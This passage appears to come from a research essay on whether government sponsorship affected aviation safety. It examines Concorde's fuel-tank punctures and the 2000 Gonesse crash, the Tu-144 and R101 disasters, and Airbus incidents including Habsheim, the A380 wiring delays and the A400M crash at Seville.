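BEA gives this technical work as the reason. Weight may also have been a consideration, because Concorde had so little to spare. Gordon Lewis, one of the engine's designers, told the seminar recorded in Owen that adding 150 kg to each engine would mean carrying five fewer passengers. But there is no evidence that weight affected the decision about the wing.

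Tanks were pierced five more times between 1981 and 1993, always on British Airways aircraft. After the modifications, tyre bursts pierced tanks only by knocking loose other equipment, such as parts of the landing-gear door or the deflector that kept water away from the engines, so the response was to change that equipment. British Airways fitted modified deflectors, for example, but a cable to restrain part of the gear door was still unfinished in 2000. Nobody reopened the question of protecting the wing, because the incidents had not revealed a weakness in its structure.

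In November 1998, Baker told the seminar that Concorde was "particularly vulnerable" to objects damaging its tyres, and praised the French pressure detector as an ingenious solution. John Hutchinson, a former British Airways Concorde captain, credited the aircraft's safety record to training, engineering support and a very strong airframe. People who knew Concorde well remembered the tyre problem but did not describe it as one that could destroy the aircraft.

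### The accident of 25 July 2000

That afternoon a Continental Airlines DC-10 taking off from Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris lost a titanium strip about 43 cm long from an engine cowling. Mechanics in Houston had fitted the strip 16 days earlier, although the manufacturer specified stainless steel. Five minutes after the DC-10 left, Air France flight 4590 ran over the strip at about 300 km/h, already too fast to stop safely.

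The strip cut through a tyre on the left landing gear, and the tyre burst. BEA concluded that a piece weighing 4.5 kg probably hit the underside of tank 5 at about 140 metres a second. The blow pushed the skin inwards and displaced the fuel behind it. Fuel hardly compresses, and the tank was too full to leave any space near the impact, so the moving fuel pushed outwards on a thin part of the skin nearby. A panel about 32 cm square broke out from the inside and fell onto the runway.

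Investigators could not reproduce this break. Their equipment could fire a 4.8 kg piece of tyre at no more than 106 metres a second, which gave it about 27 kilojoules of energy. The piece in BEA's explanation would have carried about 44 kilojoules. The tests confirmed that an impact in one place could push the skin outwards in another, and they agreed with the computer models at these lower energies. A smaller object had also pierced the tank, and British investigators thought the pressure from that puncture might have contributed just as much. So little of the tank survived that they thought no one could choose between the two explanations.

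The size of the leak is more certain. The tank held 7.2 tonnes of fuel before the flight, and its gauge showed 2 tonnes afterwards. The engines and the small puncture account for about 350 kg of the difference, so about 4,850 kg escaped through the large hole in 81 seconds, or about 60 kg a second. Two estimates based on the size of the flame gave a similar result. The leak was 15 times the one at Washington, and it released enough fuel to form an almost ideal mixture with the air for burning.

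The fuel caught fire within about a second. A spark from damaged wiring in the landing-gear bay may have lit it, or it may have ignited on hot engine parts and the flame spread forwards. The experts could not agree, but the British investigators favoured the wiring because tests had repeatedly started a fire that way. Turbulent air behind the landing gear then held the flame in place.

Both left engines lost thrust as they took in hot gas and probably debris. The landing gear did not retract, so the aircraft could not climb or accelerate. It crashed onto a hotel in Gonesse less than 90 seconds after the tyre burst, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. BEA concluded that the fire would soon have destroyed the aircraft even if all four engines had kept working.

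BEA also found mistakes that had not contributed to the accident. Mechanics had left a spacer out of the landing gear a week earlier, the first officer's medical clearance had lapsed, and the aircraft was about a tonne overweight. The crew did not comment when the controller reported a tailwind. BEA linked the way Air France's Concorde division worked to a group culture "determined and oriented towards accomplishing the mission". This is the report's most direct criticism of safety culture, but it concerns a prestigious unit inside an airline, not pressure from a ministry.

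### The grounding and the courts

Both airlines cancelled their Concorde flights that evening. Air France kept its Concordes grounded, but British Airways resumed flying the next day and declared "complete confidence" in the aircraft, Owen records. It stopped on 15 August, when it learned that the authorities were about to suspend Concorde's certificates of airworthiness. They did so the following day, on the joint recommendation of the French and British investigators, who pointed out that a burst tyre was not improbable on Concorde.

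According to BEA, the authorities then required several changes. Flexible linings went into six fuel tanks. Engineers reinforced the wiring in the landing-gear bays, and new procedures cut power to the brake fans during critical parts of a flight. Michelin supplied a different type of tyre, and crews could no longer take off if the low-pressure detector was not working. A British approval document reproduced by Heritage Concorde lists the TSS Standards and a special condition as the basis for judging the modifications.

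The Kevlar tank linings were meant to keep any leak too small to sustain a serious fire, whatever had damaged the tank. The engineers who studied the Washington incident had relied on leaks being small, and the linings gave the aircraft a way to limit them. Flights resumed in November 2001, but BEA's *Accident du Concorde* reports that the modifications had made the aircraft heavier and reduced how many passengers it could carry. Both airlines retired it in 2003.

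A criminal inquiry by French magistrates hindered the technical investigation. The magistrates let British investigators see the metal strip and the tank panel only briefly, and withheld photographs of the runway for six weeks. Britain's representative complained that this had delayed necessary safety measures. The BEA printed the complaint in its report and expressed regret for the difficulties. The obstruction came from the courts, so it is not evidence that the aviation ministry tried to protect Concorde.

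In December 2010 a French court convicted Continental and one of its mechanics of involuntary manslaughter. It acquitted two former Concorde engineers and a former French aviation official, who had faced charges over their response to the earlier incidents. An appeal court overturned the convictions in November 2012 but left Continental liable for damages.

### A danger accepted, or one nobody foresaw?

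BEA concluded that nobody could have predicted the accident, even by analysing every earlier incident in depth. No civil aircraft had ever lost part of a tank in this way. Military engineers knew that a projectile entering a full tank could create destructive pressure, but they worked with objects moving at the speed of bullets. On this reading, the engineers of 1980 tested for the danger they recognised, a direct puncture, and missed another that no one had thought of.

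The case for normalisation of deviance is that the people responsible had known for 21 years that tyre debris could puncture a fuel tank. They had also recognised that fuel could collect in the landing-gear bay and that the wiring could ignite it. Each puncture that ended without a fire made it easier to leave the wing as it was. But six punctures without a fire were weak evidence that the wing was safe, because even if each had carried a one-in-three chance of fire, there would have been about a 9 per cent chance of no fire in all six.

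Concorde's operators made tyre failures much rarer and changed parts that had pierced tanks, whereas NASA accepted more and more O-ring damage before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. But Concorde's operators also came to believe that a burst tyre would cause only a small leak. That belief rested heavily on one incident at Washington, and no later event tested it until 2000.

BEA is therefore probably right that nobody could have predicted how the tank broke, but engineers did not need to predict it to limit the damage. A lining that slows a leak works against many kinds of hole, and the known hazard was a reason to consider one. It is less clear whether a suitable lining was available in 1981, or how much it would have weighed.

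### Did political backing play a part?

BEA's account of these decisions does not connect them to political sponsorship, and mentions no minister, budget or deadline in explaining why the wing stayed unprotected. The engineers, pilots and officials in Owen's sessions on technology and flight operations talked freely about politics and money, but none linked either to the tyres. By 1980 Concorde had been in service for four years, so the governments no longer had a launch date to meet.

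The British government was also still willing to pay for improvements. John McEnery, the official in charge of the project, recalled that Britain modified the engine intakes on its own in about 1979, when France refused to take part. According to Collard, this saved more than a tonne of fuel on each Atlantic crossing. A change that saves fuel is easier to justify than one that adds weight, but the example is evidence that the government had not simply stopped spending.

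State ownership of the airlines does not explain the record either. Air France was state-owned when its aircraft was damaged at Washington, but three of the later punctures happened to British Airways aircraft after that airline was privatised in 1987.

Sponsorship may have mattered indirectly, through the size of the fleet. In 24 years the 14 Concordes in airline service made only about 84,000 flights, while the much newer A340 had already made 439,000. BEA found that having so few aircraft made it harder to deal with problems in service. Many items stayed open at the annual airworthiness meetings, including unreliable escape slides, which appeared in every report from 1994 to 1999. France changed its certification manager for Concorde five times in ten years. BEA called the supervision of Concorde "less reactive" than that of other aircraft.

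State sponsorship kept Concorde, a complex aircraft, flying in numbers too small to reveal its rarer dangers quickly. If it had sold well, there would have been far more flights to learn from. As a commercial failure, it would probably never have carried passengers without state support. BEA described the effects of the small fleet but did not blame the sponsors for them, so the link to sponsorship is an inference.

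## What did political dates do to the Tu-144 and the R101?

Concorde's sponsors tolerated repeated delays. The governments behind the Tu-144 and the R101 had dates they wanted to keep, and both aircraft had fatal crashes. The Tupolev Tu-144 was the Soviet Union's supersonic airliner. The R101 was a British government airship that crashed in October 1930 on its way to India, with the minister responsible for it on board.

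### The race to fly first

The Soviet government approved the Tu-144 in July 1963, less than eight months after Britain and France signed the Concorde treaty. Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, did not want the West to get ahead. The government's decree set the first flight for 1968, and the prototype took off on the last day of that year.

Concorde's makers planned its first flight for February 1968 but postponed it several times, until March 1969, to fix problems and test components. Brian Calvert, Concorde's technical flight manager, thought the Soviet rush to get the Tu-144 airborne "exacted a heavy penalty later". As part of that penalty, the Tu-144's designers learned less from the prototype than they could have. They had adapted a MiG-21 fighter to try out the wing, but it flew too late to influence the prototype. The fighter's test results led them to redesign the wing completely.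 The only suitable engine available in time also burned about a third more fuel than the design allowed.

At least one customer noticed these programme risks. Vasily Reshetnikov, who commanded the Soviet long-range bomber force, remembered his dismay when Tupolev offered a military version of the Tu-144 in 1972, because the aircraft missed its performance targets and was unreliable. In his account, Dmitry Ustinov, the politician overseeing the project, treated the project as a personal duty to Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor.

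### The crash at the Paris air show

On 3 June 1973 a Tu-144 stalled at low altitude during a display at the Paris air show. As the crew tried to recover, the aircraft broke up and fell on the town of Goussainville, killing all six people on board and eight on the ground.

The French and Soviet governments investigated the Tu-144 crash together and announced that they could not establish its cause. They acknowledged that a French Mirage fighter had been flying nearby and said it might have surprised the Soviet pilot, although they saw no real risk of a collision. Many people suspected a cover-up because the finding spared France hard questions about the fighter and the Soviet Union hard questions about the airliner, but the investigators may honestly have failed to find the cause.

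Some Soviet specialists later blamed the aircraft's structure. Tupolev's factories machined large parts from single slabs of aluminium alloy, some more than 19 metres long. Hidden defects in the metal could start a crack, and nothing in the design would stop it from spreading for metres. Iosif Fridlyander, an expert on these alloys, thought such defects had caused the break-up. Vadim Razumikhin wrote that the load on the aircraft when it broke up was below the design limit, and that earlier stress tests might have prevented the disaster.

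In ground tests in 1976, a Tu-144 airframe cracked at 70 per cent of its design load. If Fridlyander and Razumikhin are right, the Soviet Union was showing the aircraft abroad three years before its engineers learned how weak it was. This is the best evidence that hurry contributed to deaths in the Tu-144 programme, but the cause of the 1973 crash is still disputed.

There may have been an earlier warning. According to Polish sources, the Tu-144 prototype made an emergency landing in Warsaw on its way home from the 1971 Paris Air Show, and inspectors found a large crack. A spokesman for Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline, denied the damage.

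### Passengers for an anniversary

Aeroflot began flying mail and freight in the Tu-144 between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 26 December 1975, a few weeks before Concorde entered service. It started carrying passengers on 1 November 1977, only three days after the Soviet authorities issued the aircraft's type certificate. The passenger flights began in time for the sixtieth anniversary of the October Revolution, and officials pointed out the connection in speeches at the airport.

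By then the Tu-144 had flown about 2,340 hours in state and service tests, less than half of Concorde's total. Airbus later needed only somewhat more hours for the A350, so the number alone does not prove neglect. The ground tests are more worrying, because a second airframe had failed in 1976, in much the same way as the first, when engineers repeatedly heated and pressurised it to imitate flights. They eventually strengthened the structure and changed the controls to stop pilots from overloading it.

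In 102 passenger and freight flights, lasting 181 hours, the Tu-144 suffered more than 226 failures, 80 of them in the air. Aeroflot cancelled two flights in the fortnight after the first passenger service and blamed bad weather in Alma-Ata, but staff at its office there told a journalist who phoned that the weather was perfect.

Aleksandr Larin, a Tu-144 pilot, described a flight in late January 1978 on which seven or eight systems failed before take-off. Foreign journalists and dignitaries were on board, and those in charge went ahead to avoid the embarrassment of cancelling. More systems failed in the air, and engineers on the ground predicted that two of the three sets of landing gear would not come down. Someone informed Brezhnev. An alarm siren that the crew could not switch off sounded for the last 75 minutes of the flight, and the navigator muffled it with a passenger's pillow. All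 the landing gear came down, and the aircraft landed safely. If Larin remembered this correctly, the fear of bad publicity put passengers in danger.

Before every scheduled Tu-144 flight, the chief designer, Aleksey Tupolev, and two deputy ministers had to come to the airport, review the aircraft's condition and agree to let it fly. This procedure shows that officials took the aircraft's faults seriously, but it gave the decision to three people whose reputations depended on the aircraft flying.

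On 23 May 1978 a new version of the Tu-144 leaked fuel on a test flight and caught fire. The crew belly-landed it in a field near Yegoryevsk, and two flight engineers died. A week later Tupolev ordered operations to stop, and the last of the 55 passenger flights took place on 1 June. No passenger had died on any of them. Some of Tupolev's colleagues never forgave him. Leonid Selyakov, another Soviet aircraft designer, declared that "cowardice and progress are incompatible" and blamed the end of the project on Tupolev's failure to defend it after the crash.

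The anniversary explains why the Tu-144 began carrying passengers in November 1977 while it was still unreliable, but it doesn't explain either fatal crash. The first happened four years before passenger service began, and the second happened on a test flight of a different version. The surviving accounts don't name any engineer who asked for a later date and was overruled.

### Two airships for the same job

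The R101 is much better documented than the Tu-144. It also allows a rare comparison, because the British government paid for two airships to do the same job and built only one of them itself.

Airships were a reasonable choice for long journeys in the 1920s. Gratton (2015), in *Flight Testing the Titanic*, counts 239 people who had crossed the Atlantic by airship by the end of 1929, with no failed attempts. Aeroplanes had failed in 16 of 27 attempts, with 21 deaths. In May 1924 the British Cabinet approved a scheme to connect the Empire by airship and ordered two, each meant to carry 100 passengers.

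| | R100 | R101 |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | A subsidiary of Vickers, for a fixed price | The Air Ministry's Royal Airship Works |
| Design | Mostly conventional | Deliberately experimental |
| Engines | Six petrol, under 9 tons in all | Five diesel, over 17 tons in all |
| First long route | Canada, largely over sea | India, largely over land |
| Result in 1930 | Flew to Montreal and back | Crashed near Beauvais, France |

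The R101's crash killed 48 of the 54 people on board. The state team that built it had a different task from the R100's team, so the R100's success does not prove that the state was the worse builder. The ministry wanted the R101 to test new ideas. It also feared that petrol vapour would catch fire in the tropics, so it required its own team to use heavy diesel engines but let the R100 use petrol on the Canadian route. This safety precaution helped to make the R101 too heavy.

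The R100 was also lucky. Nevil Shute Norway, who led its team of calculators, wrote in 1933 that neither airship should have attempted a long flight at that stage: "We did it, and got away with it" (quoted in *The R.101 story*, Davison, 2015). Sir Peter Masefield, who wrote a history of the R101, thought the R100 would probably not have survived the weather in which the R101 crashed.

### The minister's timetable

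Lord Thomson, the Secretary of State for Air, launched the airship scheme in 1924 and returned to the post in 1929. That October he promised that while he was in charge "no pressure will be brought to bear on the technical staff". In June 1930 he assured the House of Lords that nobody would rush the airship.

Thomson nevertheless had reasons to hurry. Leaders from across the Empire were meeting in London that October for the Imperial Conference, which would discuss aviation, and he hoped to fly to India and back before it ended. According to Gratton, the Prime Minister had also hinted that Thomson might become Viceroy of India. On 29 August Thomson met Reginald Colmore, the director of airship development, and the ministry's top civil servant, and they decided to try to be ready to leave by 4 October. Hugh Dowding, who had just become the senior officer responsible for airships, later recalled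 that Thomson seemed certain of being back in London on 20 October. Dowding warned him that the weather might delay the ship.

The R101 was already years late, as the original timetable had put its trial flight to India in January 1927. When engineers inflated it in 1929, it could lift only about 35 tons beyond its own weight, not the 62 tons specified. They let out the gasbags to hold more hydrogen, but the bags then rubbed against the frame and leaked. In June 1930 the badly decayed outer cover split along 140 feet while the airship was at its mast. The engineers patched it so that the R101 could appear at the Royal Air Force's public display at Hendon. They began the main rebuilding only after the display, adding a new section to the hull and replacing most of the cover.

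Publicity had interfered with the R101's trials before. In November 1929 the ministry planned to take 100 members of Parliament up for lunch. Noel Atherstone, the first officer, complained in his diary that the ship had not finished its trials or received a certificate of airworthiness, and that it lacked the lift to carry so many people safely. Bad weather stopped the flight, so the politicians ate on board at the mast. Atherstone wrote afterwards that the crew had removed the parachutes and emergency rations to save weight.

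### The warnings and the last trial

Frederick McWade, the government inspector at the airship works, made the clearest objection on record. On 3 July 1930 he bypassed his immediate superior and wrote to the head of aeronautical inspection that he could not recommend extending the R101's temporary permit to fly or granting a full certificate. He thought the padding on the frame would not protect the gasbags. The head of inspection knew little about airships and consulted Colmore, who ran the project. Colmore sent a reassuring answer, and the matter went no further.

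Gratton thinks this was typical, and that officials softened each concern as they passed it up, so that Thomson heard at most a mild worry, much as happened at NASA before the Challenger accident. Gratton refers to correspondence but quotes none of it, so McWade's letter is better evidence. People did listen to bad news about performance. Vincent Richmond, the chief designer, had written frankly in January 1930 that an airship of this size could not carry 100 passengers to the East all year round.

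The captain, Carmichael Irwin, wanted a 24-hour test of the rebuilt R101, much of it at high speed, followed by a full inspection in the shed. The rebuilt ship's only trial flight, on 1 October, lasted less than 17 hours in nearly ideal weather, and a failed oil cooler prevented a run at full speed. No inspection followed. The directorate wanted to leave for India at once, but Irwin won a day's delay so that his crew could rest.

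The ministry issued the certificate of airworthiness on 2 October, although the National Physical Laboratory had not finished studying how the longer hull would behave. Irwin received the certificate on the day of departure. By then the inspectors had said they were fully satisfied with the rebuilding. Dowding asked for a full-speed test near home at the start of the voyage, but the crew apparently never made one.

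The R101 left on the evening of 4 October. The afternoon forecast had predicted winds of 20 to 30 mph over northern France, and the forecast rose to 40 to 50 mph only after the airship had left. It was still close to home but carried on. Soon after two in the morning it dived twice, hit the ground at low speed and burned. Thomson, Colmore, Richmond and Irwin were among the dead.

### What the inquiry said about pressure

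The new air minister, Lord Amulree, promised a full investigation of the R101 crash. Hansard (1930) records that the government gave the inquiry its secret and confidential papers, including letters between the Air Ministry and the Treasury, and claimed no privilege over them. Lawyers examined more than 1,100 files. Amulree said that no department had ever disclosed so much, but that nobody should treat this as a precedent. The Soviet Union released nothing comparable about the Tu-144.

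The inquiry, led by the lawyer and politician Sir John Simon, published its report in March 1931. It found that the R101 had lost a large amount of gas from one or more of its forward bags, probably after the cover tore near the nose. It blamed no individual, but concluded that the airship would not have left that evening if leaving had not seemed highly desirable for reasons of public policy.

After the report came out, John Moore-Brabazon, one of Simon's two expert assessors, congratulated Simon that "we have offended nobody", but his own notes were blunter. They listed the "subordination of technical problems to political pressure" first among the things to blame. He also wrote that the R101 had never gone through the contract trials that the R100 had to pass. Vickers had to satisfy a customer before handing over the R100, whereas the ministry was both builder and customer for the R101.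 Moore-Brabazon added that nobody on the Air Council was strong enough to veto a flight the minister wanted.

### Would it have crashed anyway?

The documents provide good evidence that the date shortened the trials and made people reluctant to postpone the departure. They provide weaker evidence that Thomson overruled his engineers. Davison quotes no order from Thomson to fly against advice, and no adviser who told him plainly not to go. Masefield believed that Thomson would have accepted a 12-hour delay if anyone had asked, although Davison warns that Masefield may have been too kind to Thomson.

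The people who knew the R101 best chose to fly in it. Maurice Dean, then a young official at the ministry, remembered safety as "the one thing no one worried about." So they probably did not knowingly accept a grave danger to please a minister, though people who badly want a flight to succeed can persuade themselves that it is safe.

The crash itself has other explanations. The R101 combined too many untried ideas, and its builders had left part of the old cover in place near the nose. An inexperienced officer had taken over the watch minutes before the first dive. Masefield blamed the decision to leave on Major Herbert Scott, the senior flying official on board, and said that he drank heavily. Davison regards claims about Scott's condition that day as conjecture. Large airships were dangerous in bad weather even when nobody had rushed their development. The US Navy's Akron, which Gratton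 describes as mature and certified, crashed in a storm in 1933, killing 73 people.

A long, fast trial in rough weather might have exposed the weak cover, or it might have caused the same crash over England. Because of the date, the first real test of the rebuilt ship was the voyage to India, with passengers on board.

### Why Concorde could be late

Like Concorde, the R101 ran late, setting out for India more than three and a half years behind its original timetable. But unlike Concorde, the R101 and the Tu-144 faced fixed political dates in the last stage of development. Thomson could not move the Imperial Conference, and nobody could move the anniversary of the Revolution. Once the aircraft were nearly ready, testing was the only thing left to cut to meet those dates.

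Concorde's sponsors were racing the Americans, and that race ended in 1971, almost five years before Concorde entered service. Further delays were expensive and embarrassing for the two governments, but no public ceremony required passengers on board by a certain day. The Tu-144 was still competing with Concorde, and entering service first was one of the few ways left to win.

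## Did state money affect safety at Airbus?

While Britain and France were still developing Concorde, they joined West Germany in planning a much more ordinary airliner, the A300. It became the first product of Airbus, Europe's most successful technology champion. Airbus had government money from the start, but most of the airlines it hoped to supply could buy American aircraft instead.

### A project its partners could leave

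In September 1967 the three governments signed a memorandum of understanding to develop an airliner with about 300 seats. It called for 75 orders by the end of July 1968. The Concorde treaty had no such break point. The governments did not cancel the airliner when the orders failed to come. The engineers reduced the design to about 250 seats so that it could use an existing engine.

Britain doubted that the aircraft would sell and had wanted it to use a new Rolls-Royce engine. It withdrew on 10 April 1969, as it faced no threat of a lawsuit like the one that had kept it in Concorde. France and West Germany signed a firm agreement seven weeks later. Hawker Siddeley, the British company designing the wings, stayed on as a subcontractor with the help of a West German loan.

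In December 1970 the partners set up a consortium, Airbus Industrie, to coordinate the national companies' work and sell the aircraft they built. After British Aerospace joined in 1979, France's state-owned Aérospatiale and West Germany's Deutsche Airbus each held 37.9 per cent, British Aerospace 20 per cent and Spain's CASA 4.2 per cent. French law did not require this type of consortium to publish full accounts, so outsiders could not easily tell what an aircraft had cost.

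State-owned Air France began flying the A300 in May 1974, but its order was little evidence of demand, as Concorde's guaranteed orders had been. By 1977 unsold A300s were standing at Toulouse. That year an American carrier, Eastern Air Lines, borrowed four for a trial, and in 1978 it ordered 23, though it could have bought from any of three American manufacturers. Airbus eventually built 561 A300s.

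### Launch aid in practice

Each government lent its national company money for its share of a new model, and the company repaid the loan through a levy on each aircraft delivered. In 1984 Britain promised British Aerospace £250 million for the A320, a short-haul airliner. The A320 sold in the thousands, and the government recovered the loan and kept collecting royalties. The A380, a double-deck airliner that can seat more than 500 people, sold only 251. Germany had lent about €940 million for it and had recovered little more than a third when Airbus announced in 2019 that production would end.

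Launch aid therefore softened the budget constraint, because taxpayers shared the loss on a model that sold badly. But the companies still had a lot to lose. A 1992 agreement between Europe and the United States, which the Americans abandoned in 2004, limited launch aid to a third of a model's development cost. The sponsors also made a separate funding decision for each model.

State money could have made it easier for Airbus to delay a delivery to fix a fault, but airlines were still waiting for their planes. A crash that frightened customers away would have hurt both Airbus and its sponsors.

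### Who could refuse to approve an Airbus

At first, the governments that lent money for Airbus aircraft also certified them, through their national aviation authorities. In 2003 the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, took over the certification of new designs. EASA does not lend to Airbus, but the governments that do are EU members.

Foreign authorities provided a more independent check. To sell in the United States, Airbus also needed a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the American government had no money in the project. The FAA relies on much of the European work and concentrates on new features and differences between the two sets of rules. Without American approval, an Airbus would have lost one of its largest markets. Concorde needed that approval too, but it could enter service with its two national airlines whatever other countries' airlines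 decided.

### The crash at Habsheim

The A320 was the first airliner to use digital fly-by-wire controls throughout. Its computers interpret the pilot's commands and block any that would take the aircraft outside set limits, such as raising the nose so far that the wing stalls. European authorities certified it in February 1988, and US authorities did so that December.

On 26 June 1988, Air France flew a new A320 at a flying club's air show at Habsheim in eastern France. The airline had received the aircraft three days earlier, and it had flown for only 22 hours. It carried 130 passengers, mostly journalists and people who had won their seats in a raffle. The pilots planned to fly slowly past the crowd at 100 feet with the wheels down. They had switched off the function that would have increased thrust automatically, so they could control the engines by hand.

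Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, records that the aircraft descended to between 30 and 35 feet. The pilots applied full power at 14:45:35, and five seconds later the aircraft hit the trees beyond the runway. Three passengers died in the fire. Official investigators concluded that the accident happened because the pilots flew too low and too slowly, with the engines idling, and applied power too late.

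The captain, Michel Asseline, said that he had applied power earlier than the recorded time and that the engines had not responded. An A320 engine needs about five seconds to go from idle to 83 per cent of full speed, and both engines had reached roughly that speed when the aircraft reached the trees. The engines worked normally if the recorded time was right, but if Asseline had applied power four seconds earlier, they took about nine seconds, which would point to a fault.

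Asseline's supporters argued that about four seconds were missing from the recording. In 1991 Airbus replied that their expert had misread a signal used to match the cockpit recording with the control tower's tape. In 1998 a Swiss forensic institute suggested that the recorders might not be the originals. Critics also cited a bulletin issued before the crash, which warned that the engines might accelerate poorly at low altitude. These claims never changed the official finding, which the sound of the engines on the cockpit recording also supported.

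The French government made the dispute worse by reaching a public verdict so quickly. *Early Findings Hint Pilot Error in Airbus Crash*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the transport minister, Louis Mermaz, announced the day after the crash that "nothing justifies halting flights of the A-320." A second Los Angeles Times report (1988) quotes the prosecutor as saying technical failure could not yet be completely ruled out, while an Airbus executive welcomed the statements as largely vindicating the aircraft.

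Pilots' unions also used the crash to reopen their campaign for a third crew member. The government replied, in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the French parliament's lower house, that many aircraft already flew with two pilots and that the A320 had not introduced the practice. The French state owned both the airline and Airbus's French partner, and its transport ministry published the accident report. This was a conflict of interest, but it does not show that anyone altered the evidence.

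The clearest failure of safety culture was at Air France. French rules set a minimum height of 170 feet for such a flight, yet the airline had made more than twenty low passes since 1987, and its operations and safety departments had approved a pass at 100 feet. This looks like normalisation of deviance. As with the R101's lunch for members of Parliament, people who wanted publicity put passengers on an aircraft that did not need to carry any. The investigators recommended banning passengers from demonstration flights. In 1997 a court convicted both pilots, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club of involuntary manslaughter.

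French investigators did find fault with the A320's design after a later accident. In January 1992 an A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The investigators thought the crew might have confused two ways of setting the descent, which used the same knob and similar displays. They recommended changes, and Airbus altered the display. State ownership did not stop the investigators from criticising the aircraft, though by then 90 people had died in the two French crashes.

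### How the A380's wiring problem stayed hidden

Airbus divided the work on the A380 among its home countries. According to The Seattle Times' *Airbus superjumbo mess not just tangled in wires* (2006), nose sections came from France, fuselages from Germany, wings from Britain and tails from Spain. Hamburg filled in part of the River Elbe to enlarge the factory there, and French taxpayers paid to widen roads so that the wings could reach Toulouse. The Los Angeles Times' *Woes May Have Airbus in a Stall* adds that the German government helped pay for the new A380 buildings in Hamburg. Moving work between countries therefore meant taking jobs from a country whose government had helped pay for them.

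Noël Forgeard, who then ran Airbus, tried and failed to get every country to use the same design software, Catia 5. Shelley explains in *What can go wrong when you give IT the large* that the German and Spanish offices were using version 4 while the French and British offices used version 5. Engineers in Hamburg could not enter their wiring changes in the shared three-dimensional model of the aircraft, so it no longer matched the wiring they were designing and could not reliably show whether the bundles of wire would fit. Workers at Toulouse discovered the problem when they tried to connect the sections and some of the wires were too short.

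The deadlines were mostly commercial, set by Airbus's promises to airlines, and they left little time to recover from setbacks. Fehring, an Airbus manager, told the journalist Kingsley-Jones that the company had been customizing aircraft for each airline while increasing production. Tests and customers' requests led to more changes than Airbus had expected, and workers on the final assembly line had to do jobs that should have been finished earlier.

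In June 2006 EADS, the Franco-German group that owned 80 per cent of Airbus, announced that Airbus as a result expected to deliver nine A380s the following year instead of 25, according to DW's *Airbus A380 Delayed Again*. The estimate soon fell further. The first aircraft reached Singapore Airlines in October 2007, almost two years late. CNNMoney's *Big plane, big problems* (2007) reports that Airbus flew another 20 assembled aircraft from Toulouse to Hamburg, where workers tore out the wiring that did not fit and replaced it by hand.

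EADS had two chief executives, one French and one German, and the crisis turned into a quarrel between their countries. SpaceDaily's *Airbus Sinks Into Chaos* reports that the French blamed faulty assembly in Hamburg, while the Germans blamed incorrect plans from France. Germany's economy minister warned France against making German workers bear the cost. Aviation Strategy's *Airbus* reports that the company delayed announcing a French chief operating officer until it could find a senior German to balance the appointment. In these conditions, a manager might hesitate to pass on news that would hurt one country's factory.

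It is harder to prove that anyone deliberately hid the problem. Forgeard and other executives had sold shares that March, which led to accusations that they already knew about the delays, but France's market regulator cleared them of insider dealing in 2009. The incompatible software and divided management explain much of the delay in finding the fault, even if nobody hid it.

In his *June 2006 Letter*, the analyst Richard Aboulafia (2006) blamed politics more broadly. He criticised governments for distorting forecasts and appointing unsuitable industrial leaders, and mocked President Jacques Chirac for declaring "total confidence" in the A380 as the news broke. The letter is an opinion, but many in the industry recognised the pressure it describes.

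The wiring crisis was a failure to manage programme risk. Airbus delivered the aircraft late instead of delivering them with bad wiring, and by the end of 2024 no one had died in an A380 accident. Customers could also switch to Boeing, as FedEx did in November 2006 when it cancelled its ten A380 freighters and ordered 777s. In 2012, when engineers found cracks in brackets inside the A380's wings, EASA ordered airlines to inspect the whole fleet, even though this was an embarrassing fault in Europe's most prominent aircraft.

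### The price of a fair return

Work-sharing slowed the A380, but it also helped to keep Airbus together. Patricia Nouveau, a researcher at the Catholic University of Louvain, has compared Airbus with Unidata, a European computer venture of the 1970s, the cloud and data project Gaia-X, and the satellite navigation system Galileo. CERRE's *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration*, which the Brussels think tank published in September 2026, presents her four conditions for successful cooperation:

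- **Weak alternatives:** governments and firms have no attractive national or foreign partner to turn to.
- **Complementary partners:** members bring different abilities and do not compete for the same customers.
- **Public demand:** governments can create early orders, which is easier for satellites than for consumer products.
- **Fair return:** each partner believes that it gets a reasonable share of the money, work and technology.

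These conditions explain whether a champion survives and sells, but none of them concerns safety. They matter to people who want to copy Airbus in other industries, including AI. The last one has a drawback, seen in the A380, because a partner that expects a fair share of the work will resist moving work elsewhere, even when that would make the project easier to manage. Public demand also makes the sponsor a customer, as with the A400M.

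### The A400M and the missing engine data

The A400M is a military transport aircraft with four propellers. Seven NATO countries launched it in 2003 at a fixed price of about €20 billion, and Airbus expected the first delivery in 2009. Airbus had leaned towards a cheaper Canadian engine, but the governments wanted a European one, so a new consortium called Europrop International (EPI) developed it.

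The contract allowed the governments to withdraw if the first flight was more than 14 months late, and by April 2009 it was. They still needed the aircraft, so they renegotiated instead and agreed in 2010 to provide another €3.5 billion. France received the first aircraft in 2013.

On 9 May 2015 a new A400M meant for Turkey took off from Seville on its first test flight. It crashed within minutes, killing four of the six crew. Hepher (2017), in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash*, used extracts from a confidential Spanish military report and three people familiar with the inquiry to explain what had happened:

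1. Airbus workers tried to install software on the engines' control computers. The first attempt failed and erased data that the computers of three engines needed to interpret how much power they were producing.
2. A later upload did not restore the data. The aircraft gave no warning on the ground, so the pilots took off without knowing that anything was wrong.
3. In the air, the three computers could not make sense of their readings and froze the engines at high power. The aircraft started to climb quickly.
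4. Air traffic controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the pilots reduced thrust. The three engines dropped to idle and stayed there, leaving one working engine.

EPI had warned Airbus and EASA in October 2014 that a mistake during installation could erase engine data, and that technicians might get no warning before take-off. EPI had been thinking of human error, whereas the data at Seville disappeared because of a technical failure during installation. The investigators still found the response inadequate and said the warning should have led to a fuller analysis of the risks of installing the software.

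It was also unclear who should have installed the software. The A400M is unusual among military aircraft in having a European civil certificate. EPI argued that under civil rules its own staff should have done the work, using its own equipment. Airbus argued that military rules allowed its workers to do it, and Spanish officials agreed because the factory was a defence site. The aircraft had two sets of rules because governments wanted a military aircraft built to civil standards, and this is the strongest connection between state sponsorship and the crash. But the division of responsibility between two companies can also be unclear in a privately funded project.

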